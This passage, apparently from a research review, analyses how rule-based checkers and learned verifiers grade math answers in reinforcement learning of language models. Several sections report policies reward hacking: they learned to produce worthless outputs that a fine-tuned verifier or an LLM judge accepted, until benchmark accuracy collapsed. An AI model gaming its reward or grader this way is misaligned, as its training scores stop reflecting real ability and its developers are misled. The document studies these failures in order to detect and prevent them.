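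Qwen2.5-Math may have gained from random rewards because it had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gains to the effect of clipping on the model's existing tendencies, or to the model's strength, and the question remains open.

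This matters most for Cai and colleagues' results, since three of their four policies belong to the Qwen family and their benchmarks include MATH500. If a policy can improve with uninformative rewards, a high score after noisy training doesn't prove that it learned from the correct rewards. Lv and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when they flipped the rewards for half the questions. Its improvement with 40% flipped must therefore have depended on the information left in the rewards.

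## Training runs in which rejected answers were rechecked

Three groups have trained policies with rewards from a real rule-based checker and sent some or all of the answers it rejected to a second check. Xu et al. and Huang et al. report that the second check raised scores. Cai et al. used the same second check as Xu et al., but three of their four models scored lower with it than without it.

### How TinyV works

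TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It receives a question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and outputs "True" if the policy's answer is correct and "False" if it isn't. Xu and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on labelled examples.

Some examples were real answers from Xu and colleagues' audit of rejected answers. To cover more kinds of false negative, they also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write synthetic examples by changing the LaTeX, approximating a number or rewriting an expression. Language models labelled these as well. The full collection held 638,000 examples, and they drew 159,000 for training, half correct and half wrong.

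TinyV's training data is half correct answers and half wrong ones, which keeps the model from favouring one verdict, but on a hard prompt most rejected answers are wrong. If one rejected answer in ten is correct, an answer that TinyV rates as 50% likely to be correct has only about a 10% chance, because the ratio of correct to wrong answers was nine times as high in the training data as it is among the rejected answers. TinyV's instructions also describe the task as finding false negatives, which could make it even more lenient.

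During policy training, TinyV checks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It receives only the answer that Prime Verifier extracts from the box, so it can't overturn the rejection when the correct answer is written elsewhere in the response.

TinyV added only about 6% to the average time per training step because its verdict is one word. Xu and colleagues also built TinyV-Think, which writes an analysis before its verdict. Policies trained with the two versions scored about the same, but training took 53.7 hours with TinyV-Think and 18.7 hours with TinyV.

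### What TinyV changed

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 problems from Big-Math. They chose problems that had produced false negatives and that other models rarely solved. For each model, one run used Prime Verifier alone and another added TinyV. A third used Prime Verifier on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a training set whose answers they describe as easy to check.

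The earlier figures for the share of prompts with no accepted answer (50% under Prime Verifier and 35% according to two much larger models) come from a run without TinyV, so they estimate what a very good second check could achieve. TinyV may recover fewer correct answers, or it may bring prompts back into the update by accepting wrong ones.

The final scores do come from TinyV runs.

| Accuracy (%) | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
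|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR problems | 53.0 | 72.6 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepScaleR problems | 55.8 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.1 | 56.6 |

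TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across four benchmarks by 2.6 points. A 10-point gain on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions with hard-to-check answers, contributed 2.5 of those points. Gupta and Joshi cite the overall averages with and without TinyV as evidence that natural false negatives lower a policy's final accuracy, but scores on the three ordinary benchmarks changed by +1.0, −1.2 and +0.8 points, an average gain of only 0.2.

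For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math contributed 1.6 points of the 2.8-point average gain and AMC 1.2, while small changes on the other two benchmarks cancelled out. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so the 4.8-point gain there means four more correct answers. This is weak evidence for TinyV, because the DeepScaleR run, which had no second check, scored three questions higher on AMC than the TinyV run.

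Xu and colleagues give one score per setup, without error bars. On HardVerify-Math, the gain was 25 questions out of about 250 for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the two runs' errors on each question are independent, these gains are about 2.3 and 1.5 standard errors. Together, the two results make a real gain likely, but the calculation ignores how much scores would vary between repeated training runs.

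The choice of training problems also had a large effect. With Prime Verifier as the only check, using Big-Math problems instead of DeepScaleR problems raised the HardVerify-Math score by 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding TinyV raised the scores by another 10.0 and 6.4 points, respectively.

Xu and colleagues also report that the policies learned faster with TinyV. The training curves are better evidence for this than their proof that false negatives slow learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the TinyV run was ahead through most of training. The proof compares how much the policy changes in one step with true rewards and with rewards that contain false negatives. It assumes that the gap between the two success rates is the same before and after the step. But then both rates rise by the same amount, so the proof can't show that false negatives slow improvement.

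### How the grader affects the result

HardVerify-Math has 250 questions: 115 from OlympiadBench, 10 from the MATH test set and 125 from Big-Math. Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer to each question at least once, so it would be a poor grader for this benchmark. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade answers on HardVerify-Math and Prime Verifier to grade those on the other three benchmarks.

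These graders could bias the comparison in opposite directions. Training with TinyV puts less pressure on a policy to write answers in the forms that Prime Verifier accepts. If the policy solved 75% of MATH500 and Prime Verifier rejected an extra 2% of its correct answers because of their form, its score would be 1.5 points too low, which is more than the reported gain on that benchmark.

If a language model accepts the same rounded or incomplete answers as TinyV, it will count some of the policy's mistakes as correct.

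The OlympiadBench questions allow a rough check because both graders apparently scored some of the same ones. If Qwen2.5-7B's 10-point gain applied equally to the 115 OlympiadBench questions in HardVerify-Math, the policy would get about 11 or 12 more of them right. The OlympiadBench scores are consistent with a test of about 670 questions, so those extra correct answers alone should raise its OlympiadBench score by 1.7 points, but the reported gain is 0.8. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the expected gain by the same calculation is 1.1 points, but the score fell by 1.0.

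Prime Verifier may have rejected many of the additional correct answers. Alternatively, most of the gain may have been on the Big-Math questions, which come from the same collection as the training problems, or the policy may have got worse at other OlympiadBench questions. People could distinguish between these explanations by grading a sample of answers from both policies without knowing which policy wrote each one.

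### A reasoning model as the second check

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR twice. One run used the Hugging Face checker alone. The other used the hybrid from their earlier test, in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model they hadn't trained as a verifier, reviews the answers that the rules reject.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Rules alone | Hybrid | Gain from the second check |
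|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 | +0.5 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 37.5 | 41.2 | +3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.5 | +0.3 |
| AIME24 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 | +5.1 |
| AMC23 | 36.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | +2.3 |

All six scores rose, and the largest gain was on AIME24, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A grader can hardly be too strict or too lenient about the form of such an answer, so the AIME24 result is better evidence of improved problem-solving than the HardVerify-Math result. But AIME24 has only 30 questions, and the gain amounts to about one and a half more correct answers per attempt at the full set.

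The table uses the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate both averages and favours whichever run varied more between checkpoints. However, Huang and colleagues also plot accuracy over time and report that the gap didn't close with further training. This makes it less likely that the rules-only run would have caught up if given the 25.7% more training time that the hybrid took. The hybrid adds much more time than TinyV does because its second check writes out its reasoning.

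The researchers checked for reward hacking by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o judge the policy's answers. The hybrid's average reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout the run. With some other second checks, the average reward diverged from GPT-4o's because the policy learned to exploit the check.

The gain is surprisingly large given how few errors the second check could have fixed. With this pairing, the policy's average score rose by 16.3 points during training, compared with 14.0 with the rules alone, a 16% larger improvement. But the pairing raised the estimated J on DeepScaleR only from about 0.935 to 0.951, which would make learning about 2% faster if J affected only the speed of learning.

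The difference may arise because false negatives cluster on certain problems. A second check can make those problems useful for training while barely changing the average J. Chance and the choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. The J estimate used answers from a stronger model, but that doesn't easily explain the difference, since the Hugging Face checker rejected fewer correct answers from weaker models.

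Huang and colleagues report that the hybrid also outperformed the rules on Skywork-OR1. The earlier estimate for this pairing was that J would fall by 0.025 on that dataset, so either the estimate is wrong for the policy's own answers or average J predicts the outcome poorly.

On WebInstruct-Verified, the set of general science questions, the hybrid led by 3.6 points, about one and a half times its lead on DeepScaleR. The rules rejected 53% of correct answers in WebInstruct-Verified and about 6.5% in DeepScaleR, an eightfold difference. The benchmarks and the second check's accuracy may also have differed, so the comparison can't show how the gain depends on the false-negative rate. It does suggest that a designer shouldn't expect the gain to rise in proportion to the rate.

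In another run on DeepScaleR, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B-Ia, a model trained to verify answers, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning. Among the DeepScaleR answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, it accepted 65% of the correct ones, and 84% of the answers it accepted were correct. By the method used for the earlier estimate, J would rise by about 0.033, twice as much as with the reasoning model.

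The average reward in that run stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Accuracy on AIME24 reached 21.7% in the final steps, slightly above the 20.4% from the hybrid's best checkpoint. That difference amounts to less than half a question, which is too small to show that xVerify trained a better policy. The run does show that a fine-tuned verifier can remain reliable through a full run of training.

### Appeals against a sample of rejections

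Cai and colleagues trained four models on DeepScaleR without injecting any errors. They compared the rule-based checker alone, a language-model judge alone, the rule-based checker with about 10% of its rejections appealed to TinyV, and the rule-based checker with both appeals and the forward correction.

The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The first figure in each cell is accuracy with one attempt, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

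| Accuracy (%), one / eight attempts | Before training | Rules | Judge | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 / 39.7 | 31.6 / 42.6 | 27.0 / 38.9 | 30.1 / 41.5 | 33.7 / 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 / 54.7 | 50.8 / 66.2 | 49.6 / 65.5 | 51.2 / 66.9 | 53.2 / 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 / 23.2 | 15.9 / 27.7 | 8.7 / 16.4 | 14.1 / 23.9 | 17.3 / 26.8 |
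| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 / 42.3 | 41.1 / 53.3 | 29.6 / 44.6 | 39.3 / 52.0 | 43.1 / 54.6 |

With one attempt, appeals alone lowered the average by 1.5 to 1.8 points for three models and raised it by 0.4 points for the DeepSeek model. Appeals combined with the forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rules for all four models. With eight attempts, the combination scored higher than the rules for only two models, and scored 0.2 points lower for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.9 points lower for Llama.

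On AIME 2024, the combination raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 15.0% to 20.3% with one attempt but lowered it from 34.3% to 31.0% with eight. The two measures may differ because the policy became more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes, without solving a wider range of them.

After this model was trained on the rules alone, allowing eight attempts raised its AMC score from 50.3% to 80.7%, but its MATH500 score only from 69.4% to 69.6%. A model whose answers vary that much on AMC should gain more than 0.2 points on MATH500, unless the sampling differed, so the eight-attempt comparison is less trustworthy.

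Cai and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds. If the seeds varied only the sampling of test answers, the reported spread leaves out variation between training runs and is too small to show whether a difference of 1.5 points would recur with retraining.

Cai and colleagues also tried the math-verify library, a rule-based checker, as the second check in place of TinyV. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.5% with the forward correction and appeals to math-verify, and 30.7% with math-verify as its only check. If this result holds, the second check would take little compute, since it needs no language model. But they describe the comparison as using the injected error rates of 10% and 20%, so it may not measure natural errors.

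### Why the two TinyV studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Cai and colleagues didn't test on HardVerify-Math, which accounted for most of TinyV's gain. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH500, OlympiadBench and a version of AMC. On the average of those three, TinyV gained 1.6 points in the first study and appeals lost 1.1 in the second, which reduces the difference between the studies from 4.6 points to 2.7.

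The small number of appeals is another likely factor. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV reviewed 7,963 rejected answers, or 8.1% of all rollouts, and overturned 22.9% of them, so relabelling could have changed fewer than 2% of all rewards. In the runs that Xu and colleagues audited, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives, so a full second check had at least ten times as many rewards to correct. Their training also lasted longer, at roughly 470 steps, compared with about 95 for Cai and colleagues, estimated from the number of appeals.

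Rechecking only a sample of the rejected answers can make a gain too small to notice, but it shouldn't turn a gain into a loss. If TinyV reviews a tenth of the rejections instead of all of them, it recovers a tenth as many correct answers and accepts a tenth as many wrong ones, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers stays the same. Some correct answers in a group will be restored while others are never rechecked. If the checker rejects all eight answers in a group and TinyV restores one of three correct ones, the restored answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other two get −0.38 each, so the three correct answers still have a positive total advantage.

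If TinyV did lower scores, the training problems could be the reason. Xu and colleagues selected problems that had produced false negatives, whereas Cai and colleagues used DeepScaleR without such a selection. When the first checker makes fewer false negatives, the second has fewer correct answers to recover but just as many wrong ones it could accept. However, Huang and colleagues also trained on DeepScaleR, and their second check raised scores. The choice of problems can therefore explain a loss only if TinyV made more mistakes than the second check Huang and colleagues used.

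The appeal statistics suggest that TinyV may have accepted many wrong answers. If TinyV reviewed 10% of rejections and those reviews covered 8.1% of rollouts, the checker rejected about 81% of all rollouts. If the checker also wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, the top of the range from the mathematical audits, only about 6% of its rejections were wrong. TinyV overturned 22.9% of the rejections it reviewed, so it would have accepted about three wrong answers for every correct one it recovered.

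The false-negative rate would have to be at least 33% for even half of the overturned answers to be correct. That is possible, because this checker compares only numbers and fractions, so it may reject many correct answers in symbolic form. An oracle would have to label a sample of the overturned answers to determine how many are correct.

TinyV may also not have been given the reference answer. Its training examples included one, but Cai and colleagues don't list it among the verifier's inputs. Without it, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would have had to assess solutions to competition problems with no answer to compare them against. TinyV is the only model-based verifier they name in their setup, so the low scores with the judge alone fit this explanation. Llama, for example, scored almost 4 points lower after training with the judge alone than before training.

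Even when TinyV reviews few rejected answers, the wrong ones it accepts can affect many updates. If the false-negative rate is 20%, the figures above imply that TinyV accepted about 18% of the wrong answers it reviewed. If each wrong answer has a 10% chance of review, there is about a 14% chance that TinyV accepts at least one in a group of eight.

Cai and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether TinyV's verdicts changed any rewards, so the appeals run may also have involved no relabelling. If the verdicts were used only to estimate the false-negative rate, they would have had no effect without the forward correction, and the appeals run would be the same as the rules-only run. The differences of up to 1.8 points between the two runs would then be due to chance, and the gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points with the forward correction would be hardly larger than chance.

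If the appeals did change rewards, the forward correction must have outweighed their harm. TinyV overturned an even larger share of rejections in that run (27%), yet the policy scored higher. The correction may have helped by weakening the worst updates, as it may have done in the runs with injected errors. With an estimated false-negative rate of about 0.78, a correct answer that the checker rejects alongside seven accepted ones gets a weight of −0.22 instead of the −2.65 that GRPO would give it. A run with the same fixed weights and no appeals would test this, but Cai and colleagues don't report one.

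### What the runs establish

The hybrid's results show that rechecking every rejection can improve a 7-billion-parameter policy on ordinary benchmarks, including one whose answers are hard to misgrade. TinyV probably improved performance on questions with hard-to-check answers, but it made little difference on other questions for one of its two models. The appeals runs don't refute either result, because they changed few rewards and may have used TinyV without the reference answer. But they show that a designer can't assume a second check will help.

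None of the three groups reports how many of the relabelled answers were correct during training. Huang and colleagues come closest with their comparison to GPT-4o, but they compare average rewards, in which opposite errors cancel. If a combined judge wrongly rejects 5% of all answers and wrongly accepts another 5%, its average reward matches the oracle's even though one reward in ten is wrong. Checking a few hundred relabelled answers at several points in a run would show how many were correct, and would cost little compared with the training.

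## Evidence of new errors introduced by the second check

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to recognise more correct answers. The new verifier beat the original on a fixed test set but did worse as a reward, because the policy learned to write worthless outputs that the verifier accepted.

The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the reasoning model that had raised scores when used as a second check on DeepScaleR. GPT-4o and the small model each judged a stronger model's answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR problems. The researchers then trained the small model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's.

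The verifier's average recall on answers that the rule-based checker had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. Estimated with the same method as earlier, J would rise by about 0.018 on DeepScaleR and 0.005 on Skywork-OR1 if the verifier were added to the rule-based checker, so the verifier met the break-even condition on both.

In the training run on DeepScaleR, the rules checked each answer first, and the fine-tuned verifier rechecked the ones they rejected. For about 450 steps, the average training reward stayed close to the oracle reward from GPT-4o. Then the training reward jumped, the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce superficial patterns with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted as correct answers.

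The same thing happened sooner on two other datasets. The first two rows of the table show accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training problems | Rules alone | Rules, then fine-tuned verifier | Rules, then general-verifier | Step where the fine-tuned verifier's reward left the oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
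| DeepScaleR | 55.0% | 55.6% | 57.0% | about 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% | about 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4% | 35.9% | 45.0% | about 200 |

The mathematics scores are the best from each run, so they understate the damage. On WebInstruct-Verified, the two rewards ended up about 0.2 apart, so at least one answer in five earned a reward that GPT-4o would not have given. The policy scored 35.9%, down from 36.4% before training.

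The hybrid's gains on Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-Verified came from general-verifier, a model that another group had fine-tuned to check answers. The estimated fall in J on Skywork-OR1 doesn't contradict the gain there, because that estimate was for the untrained reasoning model. The same method gives a rise in J of about 0.07 for general-verifier.

The fixed test couldn't reveal the fine-tuned verifier's weakness because the test answers were models' attempts to solve the problems. The false-positive rate on such answers is weak evidence of how often the verifier wrongly accepts outputs that no ordinary model would write but that a policy can learn to write for a reward.

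### Written reasoning and direct verdicts

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 471 problems paired with 13 kinds of deliberately worthless answers. Generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, accepted far more of these answers than discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly.

| Second check | Output | Worthless answers accepted | Result in training behind the rules |
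|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reasoning, then verdict | 12.3% | no sign of exploitation |
| The same model, fine-tuned | reasoning, then verdict | 18.8% | policy exploited it on three datasets |
| General-verifier | reasoning, then verdict | 7.7% | no sign of exploitation |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | verdict only | 0.4% | no sign of exploitation |

They suggest two reasons for the difference. Text in the answer can steer a verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict, and training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect may teach a model to ignore irrelevant text. But xVerify also differs from the other verifiers in its training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the output format.

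*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) suggests that a direct verdict isn't enough to prevent exploitation. It used general-purpose models as judges, which were given the reference answer and replied yes or no in a single token. Policies still exploited one of these judges, Qwen3-30B, in several runs. xVerify's resistance may therefore come from its specialised training as much as from its short output.

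Using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent these errors either. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a math model of the same size, accepted 12.0%.

### Why some weaknesses stay harmless

The untrained reasoning model accepted 12.3% of the worthless answers, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to discover how. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the more exact explanation that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply these two rates by the number of outputs in a training step to get the pattern's exposure. If 2% of a step's 256 outputs follow a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3 wrongly rewarded outputs per step.

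Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such outputs unprompted, and only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns they studied. To make exploitation possible, they added examples at controlled rates during a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. The judge then supplied the only reward, with no rule-based checker before it.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. It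 never exploited xVerify-0.5B-I, a small direct-verdict model.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's group comparison, which gives a wrongly accepted answer about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Relabelling has the same weakness in groups where every answer is wrong.

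In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a designer might after discovering a weakness. The policy exploited a different pattern each time.

These runs show which weakness a policy will find first, but not how often policies find one without help. Without the planted examples, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The runs by Huang and colleagues are better evidence of how often this happens unaided because their policy found its patterns without planted examples, though it took at least 200 steps.

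### Hardening a judge

A designer can also fine-tune a judge on worthless answers labelled as wrong. Li and colleagues did this to Qwen3-30B and compared the original and fine-tuned judges as the reward in GRPO, with ten random seeds per condition. With the original judge, false positives came to dominate and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. No run collapsed with the fine-tuned judge.

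The difference on MATH would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03 in Fisher's exact test), but the difference on GSM8K, three collapses against none, easily could (p ≈ 0.2). Li and colleagues also report a rank test with p < 0.001 on both datasets.

Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the judge cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. A few collapsed runs therefore account for much of the fall in the average, but a typical run improved too. Hardening doesn't seem to have made the judge too strict, since the policy's true accuracy was 19.0% with the hardened judge and 15.4% with the original.

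Hardening the judges did not fully protect them. When Li and colleagues searched again for weaknesses, they found patterns that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, according to Gupta and Joshi. Reward hacking also persisted with a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy and with general-verifier as the judge. General-verifier had shown no reward hacking when it ran after a rule-based checker, but the policies and training settings also differed, so the rule-based checker may not be the reason.

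*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents Master-RM, another hardened family of judges. Gupta and Joshi report that its training examples included truncated solutions labelled as wrong and that it accepted only 0.1% of worthless answers. The studies they review include no policy trained against it. When a policy in the *One Token* paper was trained against an unhardened judge, 94% of its outputs turned into one content-free phrase.

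### Errors that shift as the policy changes

The second check can get worse even if the policy never learns to exploit it, because as the policy improves, its ordinary mistakes may become harder to spot.

The strongest evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its J on Qwen3-32B's work would be at most 0.17.

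Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that every model had sometimes got wrong, so a change in the problems doesn't explain the drop. They found that weak models often contradict themselves or make basic calculation errors. Strong models make fewer of these errors and tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, which makes the solution more convincing.

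This study also found the false negative rates cited earlier, which rose from under 1% on the easiest problems to about half on the hardest. The verifiers often worked out their own answer first and then graded the solution against it. That answer was more often wrong on hard problems, and 39.1% of the wrong rejections on those problems involved such a mistake.

Neither result carries over directly to a second check that has the reference answer. Such a verifier has less need to solve the problem, and if it sees only the final answer, as TinyV does, persuasive reasoning can't mislead it. Zhou and colleagues also compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, and the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B is probably larger than the improvement in a typical run. Gupta and Joshi call drift in checkers that use references a hypothesis.

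Evidence from training is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which a judge scored the policy against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but didn't grow with a strong one. In Huang and colleagues' run with xVerify-3B-Ia, the small gap between the training reward and the oracle reward didn't grow over the seven published checkpoints. Serious drift therefore isn't inevitable, at least when the verifier has reference answers, as this one did.

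### Judges that make the same mistakes

If one verifier accepts too many wrong answers, a designer might require several to agree before relabelling an answer as correct. This works well only if the verifiers make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often they do. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

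k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

Even unanimous verdicts were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, since their errors correlated almost as strongly as those of models from the same developer. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.46.

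Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On a separate test of which of two responses is better, they were equivalent to 1.99. Kohli didn't test judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference, and their errors could be more or less correlated.

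Suppose two verifiers each accept 5% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same wrong answer 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, the rate is 2.1%, more than eight times as high. Requiring both to accept an answer still cuts false positives by more than half, but a correct answer stays rejected if either verifier misses it. The two models that labelled TinyV's training data may also share mistakes, so the hand check of their labels is better evidence of quality than their agreement.

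### Three kinds of new bias

Uneven rescue occurs when the second check recovers some kinds of correct answer more often than others. Huang and colleagues found that, of the correct answers the rules had rejected, xVerify-3B-Ia recovered 92% on MATH but 65% on DeepScaleR, and the untrained reasoning model recovered 61% on one dataset and 33% on another. Zhou and colleagues' results show a similar imbalance between easy and hard problems when the verifier has no reference. It is reasonable to infer that recovery also varies by answer format, language or topic, but these studies don't measure it.

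If the second check recovers correct answers in one form more often than in another, it could train the policy to prefer that form. Suppose the rules reject all eight answers in a group, but four are correct, two written as formulas and two in words. Without a second check, the group causes no update. If the second check recovers only the formulas, they get an advantage of +1.73, while the correct answers in words get a new penalty of −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. Nobody has shown how much this changes a policy's writing in practice.

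A verifier can inherit bias from the models that label its training data, a risk that also applies to TinyV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the training examples for their fine-tuned verifier, label their fixed test set and supply the oracle reward, so neither the test nor the oracle would expose a mistake that the verifier had learned from GPT-4o. GPT-4o rejected the patterns that the policy exploited, so the verifier didn't inherit this weakness from it. The verifier may have accepted them because of gaps in its training examples, which came from a capable model's attempts at real problems.

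Inherited bias is so far only an inference. GPT-4o's close agreement with human labels suggests that the bias is small overall, but a high average can hide bias on one type of answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* gives figures that suggest a way to test for it. Omni-Judge, a specialised verifier, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with both GPT-4o and human labels, while general-verifier had 0.72 with GPT-4o and 0.70 with human labels. A verifier that had copied its labeller's mistakes should agree noticeably more with the labeller than with people, especially on answers where the labeller and people disagree.

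Exploitable acceptance is the only one of the three errors that researchers have seen damage a policy during training. They have seen this with several judges and datasets, including in cases where the verifier reviewed only what the rules had rejected. How often it happens is less certain, because most of these experiments used small policies, and some planted patterns or used a judge as the sole reward.

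### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Running the rule-based checker first catches correct answers that the model would miss. In Huang and colleagues' fixed test on DeepScaleR, the untrained reasoning model alone accepted 77.4% of correct answers. Adding the rules before it raised this to 96.8% and increased precision from 97.9% to 98.6%. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules have both high precision and high recall.

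The rules can't stop exploitation, however, because the second check can still reward a worthless answer that they reject, as the fine-tuned verifier did.

Huang and colleagues also recommend direct-verdict verifiers. The evidence best supports xVerify, which resisted both their tests and the planted patterns used by Lyu and colleagues, and a policy trained with it showed no visible exploitation. Given Qwen3-30B's results, the recommendation shouldn't be extended to just any general-purpose model asked for a one-word answer.

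Tracking an oracle reward on a sample reveals large failures. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 training questions per checkpoint for this. If the training reward and the oracle disagree on 3% of answers, the gap between their averages has a standard error of about 0.005, so a gap of 0.2 is far too large to be chance, though a gap of 0.01 could be. Tracking only detects the problem, so the designer still has to stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

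The policy may also fool the oracle. Gupta and Joshi cite an average false-positive rate of 14.6% for GPT-4o on the kind of worthless answers used to test other judges. They also describe runs in which the policy's outputs fooled both the training judge and a separate, more trusted one. An oracle from a different developer adds limited protection if judges' errors correlate as strongly as Kohli found, so people should read some of the relabelled answers themselves.

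The most direct safeguard is to measure the second check's false positives on answers that the current policy writes and the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and also testing on deliberately worthless answers. With 500 wrong answers labelled at each of two checkpoints, a rise in the false-positive rate from 3% to 6% would be about 2.3 standard errors. The sample should include many prompts that the policy rarely solves, because wrong acceptances do the most damage there.

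## Calibrating learned reward models against rules or references

For a reward model, a false negative is a correct output that scores below the threshold or below a worse output for the same prompt.

### Moving the threshold

The invented scores below show both problems.

| Answer | Score | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.65, then a comparison with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
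| Correct, standard layout | 0.90 | accept | accept | accept |
| Correct, brief | 0.70 | accept | accept | accept |
| Wrong, fluent | 0.60 | reject | **accept** | reject |
| Correct, unusual layout | 0.35 | **reject** | accept | accept |
| Wrong, careless | 0.20 | reject | reject | reject |
| Wrong, incomplete | 0.10 | reject | reject | reject |

Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.30 recovers the correct answer with the unusual layout but also accepts the fluent wrong answer, which scores higher. No threshold can accept only the correct answer. Using the scores directly in GRPO doesn't help either, since the fluent wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.44 and the correct one gets −0.44. A comparison with the reference can fix the error because it doesn't depend on the order of the scores.

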